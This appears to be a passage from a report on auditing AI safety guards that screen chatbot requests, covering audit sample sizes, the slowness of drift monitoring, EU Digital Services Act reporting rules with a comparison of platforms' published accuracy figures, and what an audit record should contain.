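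The repairs also show that a small audit can mislead. After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu retrained the probes and tested the corrected verdicts on 300 labelled items. In one case, the guard with its new probes caught 35 of 47 harmful items, one too few to meet the standard. On a larger set with 573 harmful items, it caught 78% and passed. The small test's 95% interval ran from 61% to 85%, far too wide to check a tolerance of five percentage points.

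### How quickly monitoring can protect users

Some changes don't affect any label-free signal. If a harmless phrase becomes slang for an illegal drug, the guard may give requests that use it the same scores as before, but those scores are now wrong. The simulated label changes in *Available Guardrails* were of this kind, and turned some of a classifier's confident, correct decisions into errors. That classifier sorts users' requests by intent rather than safety.

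The monitor in this test used labels for 5% of traffic. It checked two signals at 40 points, with a strict alarm limit at each check to keep false alarms rare overall. When the simulated change affected 2.5% of outcomes, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe was one request, the monitor had only about 100 labels by then, and the change would have added two or three errors to them. If each probe was a labelled request, the system had already served 40,000 requests. *Available Guardrails* concludes that monitoring is too slow to protect traffic the system has already served.

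Harmful requests are usually much rarer than 2.5% of traffic, which makes detection even slower. Suppose the service in the worked example repeats its audit every week, and a new attack adds 200 harmful requests a week that the guard misses. If the new requests score between 0.50 and 0.80, reviewers will find about 20 harmful requests in that band's 400 weekly reviews instead of 10, and the operator may notice within a week or two. If the new requests score below 0.10, reviewers will find one about every three weeks, even with 1,600 reviews a week in that band. By then, about 600 will have passed the guard, and one example is weak evidence of a campaign.

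Monitoring can limit how long a failure lasts, but it can't protect the people harmed before the first alarm. Before launch, the operator should estimate how many harmful requests could pass between the start of a failure and that alarm. If the number is unacceptable, the service needs a lower threshold or a second safeguard from the start.

### What EU law requires platforms to report

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU text) requires intermediary services such as social media platforms to report on their content moderation at least once a year. For automated systems, the reports must include the systems' purposes, safeguards, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The Act defines content moderation as action on material that users provide, so a guard on a chatbot's own answers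 seems to fall outside this rule.

Accuracy in its literal sense, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure when harm is rare, because a guard that flags nothing is still right about every harmless item. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that platforms should report precision and recall (the detection rate). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the templates for reports from July 2025, requires accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system. Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language.

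Platforms have to explain how they calculated these figures, but the templates list the false-positive rate and the miss rate only as examples of what they may add. Platforms aren't asked for a threshold or an interval in the instructions on accuracy, though they are asked for a general description of the system's parameters in a separate field.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in this format, from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 official languages. The overall figures are also hard to compare, because the platforms seem to have measured them on very different data. If a platform's three figures describe the same items, they determine the share π of those items that were harmful. With precision p and recall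 r:

1 − accuracy = π × [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p]

The first term in the brackets counts misses and the second counts false alarms. The last column gives the result:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
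| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |

On these figures, a system that flagged nothing would have had almost exactly the same accuracy as YouTube's. YouTube's recall is so low that it may be based on an unusual definition, such as counting only fully automated removals. TikTok's figures imply that its test set was almost entirely harmful content, so they can't show how the system treats ordinary posts. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of items, because its precision and recall would give an accuracy of at least 89%, which is higher than the accuracy stated. So Facebook's recall of 52% is not evidence that its system is worse than TikTok's.

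### What to put in an audit record

An audit record should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit. For the service in the worked example, it might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Guard | name, version and input template; for a probe, also the version of the model it reads |
| Score | probability of "unsafe" as the first token, computed from the two label logits |
| Threshold | 0.80, set on 10,000 harmless requests from March for a false-positive limit of 0.15% |
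| Data | 1,000,000 requests from the first week of June, 3,000 reviewed in four score bands under version 4 of the policy |
| False-positive rate | 0.12% (0.11% to 0.13%) |
| Detection rate | 67%, but possibly 27% or lower because of the bottom band |
| Languages and types of harm | both error rates for each, with counts and intervals |
| Triggers for review | a new guard, model or policy; a flag rate 25% from normal for three days; any confirmed harm scoring below 0.10; six months since the last audit |

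A published comparison should give the same information for every guard, apart from the triggers, which only matter in service. It should also report detection rates at matched false-positive rates and whether the authors chose any threshold using the test items. Publishing each item's score and label, where privacy and licences allow, would let readers apply their own thresholds.

Reporting results by language or type of harm takes far more labels than reporting an overall result. *Available Guardrails* calculates how many decisions an evaluator must check to have an 80% chance of certifying that at least 90% are correct, when 95% actually are. For one group, the evaluator must check 179 of a guard's flags. Certifying fifty groups together takes 450 flags per group, or 22,500 in all. If 91% are actually correct, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

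Few operators could label that many flags in every language. Combining small languages into one group saves labels, but it can hide a language in which the guard hardly works. Listing each language separately is better, even if some intervals are very wide.
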